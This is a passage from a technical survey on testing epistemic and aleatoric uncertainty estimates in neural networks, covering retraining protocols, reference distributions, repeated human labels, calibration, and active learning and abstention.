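where f₀ is the function before training, k is the kernel, and X and y are the training inputs and outcomes. The kernel is the same for every start, but f₀ is not. The second term removes the differences at the training inputs but not far away from them. Infinitely wide networks therefore agree everywhere only if their initial outputs are close to zero. Kirsch describes the connection as speculative.

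Under exact Bayesian inference, epistemic uncertainty may also level off as the network widens, rather than growing indefinitely or disappearing. If the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the layer's width, as in the experiments of Foong and colleagues, the network approaches a Gaussian process, and its epistemic variance approaches a fixed value for each input. The model principle does not strictly apply here, because it requires the prior on the shared weights to stay the same.

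A fall in estimated epistemic uncertainty as the model grows is therefore not a violation by itself, but it is suspicious if the model's errors do not fall by a similar proportion. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, mutual information fell by three quarters, while the error rate fell by only a quarter, from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. The error rate is not the same as regret, but the difference between the two falls suggests that the widest networks' predictions agree more than their accuracy justifies.

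### Adding label noise

Adding noise to the training labels tests the aleatoric estimate, which should rise while the epistemic estimate stays nearly the same. Even a correct epistemic estimate rises somewhat, because each noisier label provides less information. The formula for linear regression shows how much. The table uses ten regressors and a prior variance of 1.

| Noise variance | Epistemic variance, 50 observations | Epistemic variance, 1,000 observations |
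|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.040 |

With 1,000 observations, the epistemic variance rises by less than 0.04 while the noise variance rises by 3.75, though both grow about 16-fold. With 50 observations, even the absolute rise in epistemic variance is substantial. A test can therefore fairly require the epistemic variance to stay "nearly unchanged" only in absolute terms and only for large training sets.

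*VALUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses three kinds of data to build controlled tests for image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. The tests introduce ambiguous labels and unfamiliar images separately, rather than raising the noise in steps, so each uncertainty estimate should rise with one and not the other.

- Simulated three-dimensional scans showed spheres and cubes. Blurred borders, which three simulated annotators drew differently, made the labels ambiguous. Changes in colour, shape and position made the test images unfamiliar.
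- Lung scans came with outlines of each nodule by four annotators. The unfamiliar images showed nodules with a different texture, or malignant nodules when the training data contained only benign ones.
- Street scenes from a video game had five classes, such as cars and roads, whose labels the researchers switched at random with a probability of one third. Photographs of real streets served as the unfamiliar images.

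They measured how closely each uncertainty map matched the map of annotator disagreement, and used AUROC to test whether an estimate separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. In theory, the answers to the four questions below should be yes, no, yes and no.

| Question | Simulated scans | Lung scans | Street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the aleatoric estimate follow label ambiguity? | Yes | Partly | Partly |
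| Does the epistemic estimate follow label ambiguity? | No | Often | No |
| Does the epistemic estimate detect unfamiliar images? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the aleatoric estimate detect unfamiliar images? | Depends on the ambiguity | Partly | Mostly not |

The simulated scans explain the last row. In one version, the familiar test images had blurred borders and the unfamiliar ones did not. An aleatoric estimate should then be high on the familiar images, which makes it a poor detector of unfamiliar ones, while a good epistemic estimate is unaffected by the blur. Without this difference in blur, an estimate of total uncertainty can detect the unfamiliar images as well as an epistemic estimate can. Kahl and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate's advantage grew as the familiar data became more ambiguous.

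On the lung scans, both estimates were high at the edges of nodules, where the annotators disagreed. Kahl and colleagues count this as a failure to separate the two uncertainties, and conclude that methods which separate them on simulated data may not do so on real data. But the training data may also leave the correct probabilities at these edges uncertain, in which case the epistemic estimate should be high there too. The annotators' outlines alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

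Earlier papers disagreed about whether the spread of predictions over altered copies of an image, such as rotated ones, represents aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Under this design, the mutual information of these predictions behaved much like that of an ensemble, so Kahl and colleagues classify the spread as epistemic.

### The dispute over correlated estimates

Many researchers have instead measured how closely the aleatoric and epistemic estimates agree across an ordinary test set. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the entropy split to 12 methods that produce a second-order distribution. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. They conclude that the two estimates capture practically the same thing.

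They recognise that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so models have less data to learn from for the ambiguous ones. To estimate the unavoidable part, they correlated the entropy of human labels with the models' epistemic uncertainty from another decomposition, and got at most 0.45. They also point to a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and a score based on the distance between features. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images and was unrelated to human disagreement.

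This pair is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty can be separated in the same way. The feature distance had been tuned on corruptions as severe as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. The results on out-of-distribution detection also showed that a distance between features does not necessarily track regret.

Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true components may be correlated, for example because a predictor makes most of its errors on ambiguous images. They treated the human labels as the true distribution and found a correlation between Bayes risk and regret of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H and up to 0.62 on other image datasets. A high correlation between the estimates could therefore reflect a real correlation between the components.

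A simple calculation supports the principle behind this reply. Suppose three groups of inputs have noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 10, and a model estimates the mean of each group from 100 observations. With a broad prior, the correct epistemic variances are 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so their rank correlation with the noise variances is 1. They are still different quantities, since four times as much data would divide the epistemic variances by four and leave the noise variances unchanged. Retraining can reveal this difference even though a correlation on one test set cannot.

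The correlation of 0.87 may be somewhat too high, because both components are estimated from the same small set of about fifty labels per image. Suppose an image is clear and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999. If all fifty annotators agree, the measured Bayes risk is 0 and the regret is 0.001 nats. If one annotator clicks on the wrong class by mistake, and the network gave that class the remaining probability, the measured Bayes risk rises to 0.098 nats and the regret to 0.041. Such joint increases could add to the correlation among images that nearly everyone labels the same way.

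The reply is strongest for CIFAR-10, where the estimates are only slightly more correlated than the measured components. It does not explain the ImageNet results, where the best available comparison still gives a correlation of 0.78 or more between the estimates and 0.45 or less between the measured components. It also does not show that current methods separate the components well. Paplhám and colleagues used two datasets where total risk and regret ranked the images differently, and measured how far each method was from the best possible trade-off between avoiding total risk and avoiding regret. Combining a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates typically brought it only 4 per cent closer on one dataset and 9 per cent closer on the other than using the better estimate alone.

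### A protocol

The following procedure combines the data and noise tests. It suits a classification dataset with at least 32,000 training examples, and the sizes can be scaled down for smaller datasets.

1. Set aside test inputs and use the same ones throughout. Include some from a region or class that the training data hardly cover, and report them separately.
2. Put the training examples in random order and take the first 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 32,000, so that each subset contains the previous one. Repeat this with five random orders.
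3. Train a complete model on every subset, with new random seeds for each order. For an ensemble, this means training all its members again. Keep the architecture and regularisation fixed, and train until the loss on validation data stops improving, not for a fixed number of passes.
4. Record the average epistemic estimate, total uncertainty and log loss for each group of test inputs, without rescaling them.
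5. For each doubling of the data, compute the change in the average epistemic estimate in each of the five orders. Count a violation if the mean change is an increase of more than 2.8 times its standard error. If the changes are roughly normal, an estimate that has levelled off exceeds this limit by chance in about 2.5 per cent of steps. Report the size of every violation, and do not count increases at single inputs.
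6. Check that the estimate also falls substantially between the smallest and largest subsets. An estimate that never changes has no violations under step 5.
7. Add examples from the poorly covered region only. The estimate should fall more there than elsewhere, which an estimate that merely shrinks with the size of the dataset cannot achieve.
8. Replace 0, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the training labels with random classes, at two of the training-set sizes. The aleatoric estimate should rise by a known amount. With ten classes and 20 per cent random labels, for example, the label entropy of an unambiguous image rises from 0 to 1.25 bits. Any rise in the epistemic estimate should be smaller with the larger training set. If it is just as large, the method is probably counting noise as ignorance.

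Using five orders in step 2 matters more than using many test inputs, because all test inputs share one training set. Subsets from different orders overlap more as they grow, because they come from the same pool of data. Only fresh datasets, which usually require a simulation, would show the full variation between training sets.

A test can vary model size in the same way, but the result should not count as a pass or a failure. Plotting the epistemic estimate and the log loss together is more informative, because it can reveal sizes at which the estimate collapses while the loss does not improve.

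## Reference values from retraining and repeated labels

The retraining tests described so far compare a model with itself under changed conditions. An evaluator with enough computing power, or with several labels for each input, can also construct a reference value for the epistemic estimate. Each method covers a different part of epistemic uncertainty.

### The reference distribution

Jiménez and colleagues define the reference distribution as the spread of predictions at an input when a developer trains the same method on many fresh datasets of equal size, with several random seeds for each. Let f be the predicted mean, D the dataset and γ the seed. The law of total variance gives

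Var(f) = E_D[Var_γ(f | D)] + Var_D(E_γ[f | D])

The first term is the variance due to randomness in training, and the second is the variance due to the choice of dataset.

Suppose two networks trained on one dataset predict 1.0 and 1.4, and two trained on another predict 2.0 and 2.4. The variance within each pair is 0.04. The pair averages, 1.2 and 2.2, have a variance of 0.25, so the total variance is 0.29. A deep ensemble trained on only the first dataset would give a variance of 0.04.

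Jiménez and colleagues estimated the reference distribution for the fast sine curve described earlier. They drew inputs from a Beta(1.2, 0.5) distribution, which puts only about 18 per cent of them below 0.4, where the curve oscillates. For each training-set size, they simulated 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. The table compares the average reference variance with several methods' estimates of epistemic variance.

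| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |

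The variance estimated with the ten-member deep ensemble was 17 per cent of the reference variance with 100 points and 31 per cent with 500. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the ensemble captures only the randomness of training, because its estimates came much closer to the reference once they removed the variance due to data. This may not fully explain the shortfall, because they also found that training randomness was the larger component at almost every input. An ensemble that captured all of this randomness should have given more than half of the reference variance, unless a few inputs dominate the averages.

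Averages can also match by coincidence. With 500 points, the evidential network's average epistemic estimate equals the reference value, but its aleatoric estimate is far from the true noise. Comparing estimates at each input is therefore more informative, although the reference is noisy at that level. A variance estimated from 20 datasets has a random error of about 32 per cent if the predictions are roughly normal, which is small enough to detect a sixfold shortfall but too large to rank similar methods.

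### Why the reference leaves out bias

Under squared loss, a model's regret averaged over datasets and seeds equals the variance of the reference distribution plus the squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true mean. The reference distribution does not capture this bias.

Reference variance can be misleading because it leaves out bias. The mean of ten observations with noise variance 1 has a variance of 0.1. Halving that mean reduces the variance to 0.025. If the true mean is 2, the halved estimate is wrong by 1 on average, and its expected squared error is 1.025, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary mean. Judged by the reference variance alone, the much worse estimator appears more certain. Regularisation in neural networks has a similar effect.

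The same problem arose in the simulation. On the left, where the networks failed to follow the oscillations, the reference variance fell as the training set grew, although the predictions stayed wrong. The aleatoric estimate included the errors. With 100 training points, the ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147. Its square, which is comparable with a variance, was 0.022, three times the epistemic estimate.

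In a simulation, the evaluator knows the true curve and can add the squared bias to the reference variance. With real data and only one label per input, the evaluator can estimate only the variance.

### Disjoint parts of real data

A developer with a very large dataset can approximate fresh datasets by splitting it into non-overlapping parts. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 parts of 12,067 and trained five networks on each part to predict the logarithm of trip duration. The average variance across the 500 networks was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training randomness. A deep ensemble trained on a hundredth of the data had an average variance of 0.0083, or 64 per cent of the variance across the 500 networks. The ensemble's variance was below this reference on about 80 per cent of test trips according to the paper's text, or about 70 per cent according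 to a figure caption.

The resulting reference applies to models trained on 12,067 trips. A developer deploying a model trained on all 1.2 million trips has no second dataset of that size for comparison, and must assume how the variance shrinks as data are added. All the parts also come from the same city and months, so the reference cannot include uncertainty about other conditions.

They also needed a reference for the noise, so they averaged the noise estimates of five networks trained on the full dataset. If those networks share an error, the reference contains it too.

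### The bootstrap

When a dataset is too small to divide, an analyst can simulate fresh samples with the bootstrap, which means giving the existing training examples random weights, training on the weighted data, and repeating this with new weights. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the mutual information between the resulting models approaches the Bayesian value as the dataset grows. The proof requires a correctly specified model whose parameters can be identified from the data, and they acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful for neural networks.

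They then split the bootstrap's mutual information into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to random seeds, and compared both with a deep ensemble trained on the original data. The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted through the test inputs.

| Dataset | Data part ÷ seed part | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
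| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

These slopes imply that the ensemble's estimate was about 54 to 78 per cent of the bootstrap total. The taxi result is in the same range. Jain and Bates use the large share that ensembles capture to explain why deep ensembles work well, while Jiménez and colleagues call the estimates incomplete because of the share they miss.

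The data part may be even smaller than the table shows. Jain and Bates used four seeds per reweighted dataset for ImageNet and ten for the others. Averaging four networks leaves a quarter of the seed variance, which the split counts as data variance. Mutual information behaves like a variance when members differ little, so the corrected ratio is about 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 for ImageNet and about 0.11 for CIFAR-10. The correction assumes that each reweighted dataset had its own seeds. The taxi experiment, with five seeds per part, may need the same correction.

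Jain and Bates suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. However, a larger ensemble would not remove the variance due to data or any shared bias.

The bootstrap cannot add examples that the original sample lacks, so a region without training data stays empty in every bootstrap sample. Any variance in the predictions there depends on how the models extrapolate. In the sine experiment, training each ensemble member on a resampled 60 per cent of the data did not bring the estimate closer to the reference.

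### Fifty labels for one image

Repeated labels let the evaluator estimate p*(y|x) directly. CIFAR-10H has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 45 of 50 annotators choose "cat", the estimated probability is 0.9, with a standard error of about 0.04. Paplhám and colleagues insert the label frequencies into the regret formulas to measure the regret for every image.

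Unlike the reference distribution, measured regret includes bias, because it compares the prediction with the outcome probabilities rather than with other predictions. The measurement does not show where the regret came from. Paplhám and colleagues note that it combines the effects of a limited model class, imperfect optimisation and finite data.

Fifty labels are enough to detect large regrets but not small ones. Under Brier loss, sampling noise from n labels raises the measured regret by an average of (1 − Σp²)/n, where p ranges over the true class probabilities. With two classes, a true probability of 0.9 and fifty labels, this is 0.0036. That is about 1.5% of the regret of a prediction of 0.55, which is 0.245, but more than four times the regret of a prediction of 0.88, which is 0.0008.

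An evaluator can remove this error on average by subtracting (1 − Σp̂²)/(n − 1), where p̂ contains the observed frequencies. The correction matters most when comparing clear images with ambiguous ones. Without it, ambiguous images appear to have more regret just because their labels vary more.

Paplhám and colleagues also used eight image datasets from the DCIC collection, which cover subjects such as plankton and tree species. For another dataset, APPA-REAL, in which people guess the ages of faces, they treated the guesses for each face as a distribution over whole years. These datasets have repeated labels for training images too, so researchers can train a network on either the full label distributions or one label per image and measure its regret in both cases.

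### The regret-coverage curve

To test an epistemic estimate against measured regret, Paplhám and colleagues imagine a system that declines to answer when the estimate is high.

1. Sort the test inputs by their epistemic estimate, from lowest to highest.
2. For each fraction κ between 0 and 1, accept the fraction κ of inputs with the lowest estimates.
3. Compute the average regret of the accepted inputs.
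4. Plot this average against κ, which is the coverage, and measure the area under the curve.

A good estimate accepts the low-regret inputs first, so its curve stays low until coverage approaches 1. The area also depends on how good the predictions are, since a model with little regret anywhere has a small area even if its estimates are random. The normalised area corrects for this:

normalised area = (area − best area) / (random area − best area)

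Sorting the inputs by their true regret gives the best area. The normalised area is 0 for a perfect order and 1 on average for a random one.

In an example with four inputs, the regrets are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and we average the curve at coverages of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent.

| Order of acceptance | Average regret at the four coverages | Area | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 (best) | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.0875 | 0 |
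| 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.1375 | 0.44 |
| Random, on average | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.2000 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 (worst) | 0.50, 0.35, 0.27, 0.20 | 0.3292 | 2.15 |

Like AUROC, the score depends only on the order of the estimates, but evaluators can also use repeated labels to check their size. Mutual information is a forecast of log-loss regret, so an evaluator can group images with similar mutual information and compare each group's average mutual information with its average measured regret.

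### Is annotator disagreement the true distribution?

Measured regret is meaningful only to the extent that the label frequencies match the distribution the model is meant to learn. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators call a blurred animal a cat and 30 per cent call it a dog. A model that predicts what an annotator will say should learn this 70/30 split. But if the task is to identify the animal, the model should learn how often photographs that look like this one actually show cats, which could be 95 per cent of the time.

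The training and test labels may also come from different processes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 learns from the original labels, one per image. If the people who supplied those labels had different instructions from the CIFAR-10H annotators, a network that learned the original labeling process perfectly would still have regret on CIFAR-10H.

A related objection in *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is that probabilities estimated from human labels depend on the annotation protocol as well as the number of labels. Paplhám and colleagues call the annotator distribution a benchmark reference, which is a weaker claim than calling it the truth.

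*ProbabilityBench* avoids the problem by simulating the whole process that generates the cases. In one of its tasks, a simulated worker writes a report with a 16-letter identifier. With probability 0.5, the worker hides a secret letter at a fixed position in the identifier; otherwise, all 16 letters are random. The model under test receives the identifier and a range of m letters that contains the secret one. If the letter at the fixed position is in this range, the probability that the worker hid the secret is exactly 26/(26 + m), or 0.765 for a range of eight letters. If the letter is outside the range, the probability is zero.

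With such exact probabilities, an evaluator can compute regret without label noise or doubts about annotators. But the tasks are less realistic, because Dai and colleagues wrote each task's rules by hand and produced the case descriptions from fixed templates. A good result may therefore not carry over to real cases.

### Two labels for the same input

Two labels per input provide much of the benefit of repeated labels. In the earlier example, every member of ensemble A predicts 50/50, while half the members of ensemble B are certain of one class and half are certain of the other. The two ensembles get the same loss on a single label but different losses on a pair of independent labels for the same input.

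| | Probability that the labels match | Log loss if they match | Log loss if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.5 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Ensemble B | 1 | 1 bit | infinite |

For two classes, the probability that both labels in a pair are class 1 is the average of the members' squared probabilities. This equals the square of their average probability plus the variance of their probabilities. Pairs of labels therefore test the variance, while single labels test only the average.

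An evaluator can use this to check an existing ensemble. Suppose it predicts close to 50/50 for 1,000 images, and its members' probabilities have a variance v of 0.02. It then predicts that two labels for the same image match with probability 0.5 + 2v, or 54 per cent. If 80 per cent of the pairs match, the true probabilities of these images must have a variance of about 0.15. The standard error of the observed share is only about 1.3 percentage points, so the ensemble clearly underestimates epistemic uncertainty.

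The two labels must be independent given the image. If the same annotator labels an ambiguous digit twice, the labels will usually match, and uncertainty caused by the ambiguity will look like epistemic uncertainty.

### Training a model to predict pairs

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) build the same idea into training. Their network predicts one label, then a second label for the same input after seeing the first. The first label helps only if the network has not already learned the outcome probabilities, and in that case the network should change its prediction. They compare this to a student who copies a neighbour's answer only when unsure.

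The change in the prediction gives an epistemic variance for label y:

V(y|x) = p(y|x) × [p(y | x, first label is y) − p(y|x)]

If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and raises it to 0.8 after learning that one annotator chose "cat", the variance is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12. The same formula gives 0 for ensemble A and 0.25 for ensemble B.

Johnson and colleagues define second-order calibration to specify when this value is correct. For each group of inputs that a model does not distinguish, its prediction must equal the average of their true probabilities, and its reported variance must equal the variance of those probabilities. They prove that a model is second-order calibrated for single labels if and only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense for pairs of labels. Ordinary methods for training and checking calibration can therefore be used for epistemic uncertainty.

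A calibrated variance also limits how often predictions can have large errors. If the variance is 0.01, then by Chebyshev's inequality the true probability differs from the prediction by 0.3 or more for at most 11 per cent of the inputs in the group.

Pairs of labels can also reveal bias. Johnson and colleagues simulated a two-class problem in which the true probability varied slowly in some places and quickly in others. With a large training set, an ensemble and a Gaussian process with unsuitable assumptions both gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where their predictions were wrong, while an evidential network gave high estimates in a region where its predictions were good. The pair method's variance matched the actual squared error even where the network fitted poorly. They also report that the method had better second-order calibration on CIFAR-10H than several existing methods.

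The guarantee applies to averages over groups of inputs from the population that supplied the pairs. It does not apply to inputs unlike that population, which should have the most epistemic uncertainty in near–far tests.

### Joint predictions over several inputs

A joint prediction assigns a probability to a whole set of labels, which may belong to different inputs. Suppose that two photographs are nearly identical. Half of an ensemble's members assign probability 1 to both showing cats, and half assign probability 1 to both showing dogs. The ensemble's log loss is 1 bit on each label separately. If the two labels match, its log loss on the pair is also 1 bit, whereas it would be 2 bits for an ensemble whose members all assign 50% to cat and 50% to dog for each photograph.

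This comparison needs only one label per photograph, but it detects ignorance only when the same ignorance affects both predictions. If the members' disagreements about two photographs are unrelated, the joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities, and single labels are again uninformative.

The labels in a real test set also all come from one true function, so even a large test set gives only one draw of the errors that inputs share. Osband and colleagues address this in *The Neural Testbed* (2021) by generating many classification problems from random neural networks and scoring joint predictions, which cover several labels at once, on each problem. They found that several popular Bayesian methods make poor joint predictions. In a bandit task, where a program repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward, success was strongly correlated with the quality of joint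 predictions but not significantly correlated with the quality of predictions for single inputs.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) repeated the comparison with existing open-source methods. Most were statistically indistinguishable from a well-tuned ordinary network when predicting single labels, but they differed clearly when predicting sets of ten labels. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same pattern and proposes the epinet, an addition to an ordinary network that improved joint predictions with less computation than the alternatives.

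These results show that methods can score equally on single labels yet differ greatly in their epistemic uncertainty. The ranking of methods is less certain to hold on real problems, because random neural networks generated all the testbed's data, which favors methods whose assumptions are close to that process.

### Higher-order calibration

A variance describes only part of a second-order distribution, so Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, require the entire distribution to be right. A model is higher-order calibrated if, across all inputs for which it reports the same second-order distribution, the true outcome probabilities have exactly that distribution.

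Their example is a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a patient needs a cast, and gives each scan in a large group a 50 per cent probability. Its second-order distribution should look like ensemble A if every scan is ambiguous, and like ensemble B if half the scans clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half clearly show that it isn't.

Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the aleatoric estimate in the entropy split then equals the average true entropy within the group, and that the mutual information equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. Because a calibrated model predicts that mean, the mutual information also equals the model's average log-loss regret in the group. The theorem holds for any form of the true distribution, whereas the usual Bayesian guarantees require the true model to be among the candidates.

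Testing the condition requires several labels per input. Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels for one input a k-snapshot and define a weaker form of calibration for each k. This form approaches full calibration at a rate of 1/√k, and k labels per input are enough to estimate the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities.

Two labels per input are enough to split the Brier measure of total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric part, 1 − Σp², is the probability that two independent labels differ. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of the pairs differed, so the average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.2. The total for a 50/50 prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for the epistemic part. Shannon entropy is not a quadratic function of the probabilities, so estimating it takes more labels.

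Observed label frequencies are only estimates of the true probabilities, and they can be far off when each input has few labels. If every input has a true probability of 0.5, two labels per input give, on average, a frequency of 0.5 for half the inputs, 0 for a quarter and 1 for a quarter. The average error is 0.25, and with fifty labels it is still about 0.06. Dai and colleagues measured this effect using their exact probabilities. When k, the number of labels per input, was small, a model could match the distribution of snapshots well and still be far from the distribution of true probabilities. More labels per input narrowed the gap.

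Larger snapshots soon become hard to learn from. One of Ahdritz and colleagues' calibration procedures needs a number of examples that grows as the number of classes to the power k, where k is the number of labels per snapshot. With ten classes and five labels, that power is already 100,000.

Calibration also does not make an estimate informative. A model that gives every X-ray the same second-order distribution can be perfectly higher-order calibrated if that distribution matches the whole population, but a doctor cannot use it to identify which scans are uncertain. An evaluator should therefore report calibration together with a measure of how well the estimate separates inputs, such as the regret-coverage curve.

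Some outcomes occur only once, a limitation that Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital can ask a second doctor for an opinion about a scan, but it cannot observe a second time whether the same patient's bone healed. Replacing outcomes with doctors' opinions gives repeated labels, but it changes the question from whether the bone healed to what doctors think, as it does for the blurred animal.

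### Near-exact posteriors

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo provides another kind of reference for Bayesian methods and needs no extra labels. As in the gap tests, the evaluator runs it on the same network, prior and data as a method that uses less compute, so any difference between their results suggests an error in that method's approximation.

Izmailov and colleagues, in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), used hundreds of specialised processors to extend the method to modern image networks. They call the method the most precise tool so far for studying these posteriors.

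*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) examined the published CIFAR-10 samples. Separate runs of the sampler, called chains, differed in accuracy by up to 8 per cent on some kinds of corrupted images, far more than samples within a chain did. The chains therefore seem to have explored different regions of the posterior. Before using such samples as a reference, an evaluator should compare the epistemic estimates from separate chains, because a method that uses less compute cannot meaningfully match the reference more closely than the chains match each other.

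Even a perfect sampler does not test the prior or the model. In the earlier coin example, it would have confirmed both analysts' posteriors, although one was almost three times as wide as the other.

A posterior sample can be far from the reference distribution. In the sine experiment of Jiménez and colleagues, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with 100 training points gave an average epistemic variance of 2.1, about fifty times the reference value. The true curve stays between −1 and 1, and no distribution over that range can have a variance above 1. Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high value to the method's failure to learn the function from so little data. The prior may also have allowed implausibly large outputs, or the sampler may not have run long enough, since it drew 200 samples and discarded the first 50.

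Some disagreement would remain even with a suitable prior and a long run, because the posterior describes which functions are plausible given one dataset, while the reference distribution describes how a network's predictions would change if it were trained on a different dataset. The predictions of a heavily regularised network may hardly change, even though many functions fit its training data.

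Repeated labels can help to show whether an error comes from the inference or from the model. If an approximation agrees with several consistent chains but its mutual information is far below the measured regret, better inference will not solve the problem, and the developer should reconsider the prior or the network.

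## Active learning, abstention and whether the tests agree

Few datasets have repeated labels, so researchers more often test whether an epistemic estimate is useful in a task. In active learning, a program uses the estimate to choose which inputs people label next. In abstention, also called selective prediction, a model uses it to decide which inputs to decline. Both tests work with one label per input, but the epistemic uncertainty at the input is not the ideal score for either.

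### Choosing which inputs to label

1. Train the model on a small labelled set. Keep a large pool of unlabelled inputs and a separate test set.
2. Compute the score for every input in the pool and request labels for the inputs with the highest scores.
3. Retrain the model with the new labels and record its test accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, and average the accuracy over the rounds.
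5. Run the same procedure with randomly chosen inputs as a baseline.

On CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. An ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images had an average accuracy of 77.6 per cent, compared with 83.1 per cent for a deep ensemble trained on images selected using its mutual information. Not all of this difference is due to better selection, because an ensemble is usually more accurate than a single network trained on the same labels.

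On the age-guessing dataset APPA-REAL, every method also had its own random baseline. NatPN, a relative of evidential networks, had an average error of 11.0 years when the examples to label were chosen at random and 7.8 years when it chose them by its epistemic estimate. This was the largest improvement of any method, yet NatPN still ranked thirteenth of fourteen by error. Its high starting error left more room for improvement, so the gain doesn't cleanly measure the quality of the epistemic estimate either.

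If the goal is low average loss on test inputs, the best single input to label is the one with the highest expected error reduction:

s(x) = R(D) − E[R(D ∪ {(x, y)})]

Here R(D) is the model's average loss over the test distribution after training on dataset D, and the expectation is over the unknown label y. Retraining does not change the Bayes risk, so s(x) is the expected fall in average regret.

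An input with high regret can have a low s(x) if few test inputs resemble it. Suppose a model estimates the means of two groups, both with noise variance 1. The common group makes up 99 per cent of test inputs and has 20 labels, while the rare group has two labels.

| Group | Regret now | Regret after one more label | Fall in average regret over all test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/20 = 0.050 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.0024 |
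| Rare | 1/2 = 0.500 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 0.0017 |

The regret in the rare group is ten times as high, but a label from the common group reduces the average loss more.

Computing s(x) exactly for a neural network would require retraining it for every candidate input and every possible label. In the first round on CIFAR-10, that is 49,000 images times ten classes, or 490,000 training runs. Most programs therefore use a score that takes less computation, such as mutual information. Mutual information is ideal for learning as much as possible about the model's parameters from one label, which is a different goal.

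Mutual information is less suitable for choosing many inputs at once. If two photographs are nearly identical, each label may provide 1 bit of information on its own, but the two together still provide only about 1 bit. A program that requests labels for the 1,000 highest-scoring images may use some of those requests on near-duplicates. An accurate epistemic estimate can do poorly in this test because of how the program forms batches.

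### Declining to predict

For the abstention test, the evaluator accepts the inputs with the lowest scores first, as for the regret-coverage curve, but averages the loss on the observed labels instead of the regret. The area under this risk-coverage curve is small if the model declines the inputs with the highest losses first.

The ideal score for abstention is the total risk. If declining an input carries a fixed penalty ε, the model should answer when its expected loss is below ε, whether that loss comes from randomness or ignorance.

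Paplhám and colleagues illustrate the difference from regret with two images.

| Image | True probability of "cat" | Predicted probability | Bayes risk | Regret | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Clear | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.60 nats | 0.60 nats |

A model that abstains by total risk declines the ambiguous image first, whereas ranking by regret puts the clear image first because a better prediction is possible for it.

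Regret is the right score if the model can consult an expert who knows the true probabilities instead of answering. Suppose consulting adds a loss of δ. The expert still incurs the Bayes risk, because the outcome is random even when its probabilities are known, so consulting removes only the regret. The model should therefore defer to the expert when its regret exceeds δ. In the example, before adding δ, consulting reduces the expected loss by 0.60 nats for the clear image and by nothing for the ambiguous one.

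A developer may also want to limit both total risk and regret while answering as many inputs as possible. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the ideal score is then

(1 − λ) × Bayes risk + λ × regret

for some λ between ½ and 1. At λ = ½ it ranks inputs by total risk, and at λ = 1 by regret. The order of the two images changes at a λ of about 0.54, so even a slight extra emphasis on regret reverses it.

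### Five selections from one problem

To compare the ideal scores without estimation error, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of the training data. Inputs run from 0.01 to 1. The function oscillates fast near the left end, where there is little noise. The training density drops to 2 per cent of its usual value around 0.4. The noise variance, 4x⁴ + 0.001, becomes large towards the right end.

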